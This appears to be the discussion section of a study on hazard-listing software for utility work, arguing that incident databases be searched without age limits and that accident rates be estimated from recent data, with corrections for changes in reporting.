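These results suggest that hazard software should search every record, however old, when listing hazards. They also suggest that it should estimate rates by dividing recent incident counts by the amount of work done, with older data adjusted for known changes.

The main reason to set no age limit on the list is that a short search period can miss rare kinds of accident. If a kind of accident enters a database once every 20 years on average, a search of the last five years has a 22 per cent chance of finding a report of it. The chance rises to 39 per cent for a search of ten years and 83 per cent for 35 years, about the span of HARNESS. If the documents in HARNESS were spread evenly over time, a five-year limit would exclude six in every seven.

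Old reports add clutter, and a planner who has to read about a hoist that the manufacturer withdrew in 1995 will trust the next result less. It would be better to remove a record when the site no longer has the hoist or gas involved than when the record reaches a certain age, because some sites still use equipment from 1995 and others have already scrapped equipment from 2020. This is more work than setting a date filter, since someone has to maintain a list of what the site has. Smetana and colleagues designed their system so that new incidents can turn up in later plans, but a growing database also needs a way to retire records.

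A more serious objection to using old reports is that they can contain outdated advice, such as a procedure that is now illegal. The software could take the hazard from the old report and the control from current rules, and print the report's date beside the hazard. This requires telling hazards from controls, which a language model will sometimes get wrong, so a person should check any control that appears only in an old document.

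The rule for rates is harder to follow because recent years may contain no accidents, and the planner then has to choose between the utility's own old records and other utilities' new ones. Other utilities' records are better if the work has changed a lot and is similar everywhere, while the utility's own are better if its site is unusual and its methods have stayed the same. If neither source closely matches the planned work, the forecast should be a wide range, because a precise number from any weighting formula would be misleading.

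Recency weighting can also magnify the effect of a change in reporting. If a new rule doubles the share of injuries that employers report, weighting with a short half-life will make the work look much more dangerous even if the risk hasn't changed. The analyst therefore has to correct for changes in reporting before applying weights, and someone has to keep a log of those changes.

A planner who sees an old hazard beside a recent rate close to zero might also drop the control that keeps the rate low, such as ventilation in the pits beside sewers. The software should therefore leave the rate blank unless it can show which controls were in place.

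Das and colleagues could test the rule for lists with the data they already have. They would run each of a set of recent work plans twice, once against all the earlier records and once against only those from the five years before the plan. Experts who didn't know which version they were reading would mark the hazards that applied to the job. If the older records added almost nothing except false alarms, an age limit would be justified.
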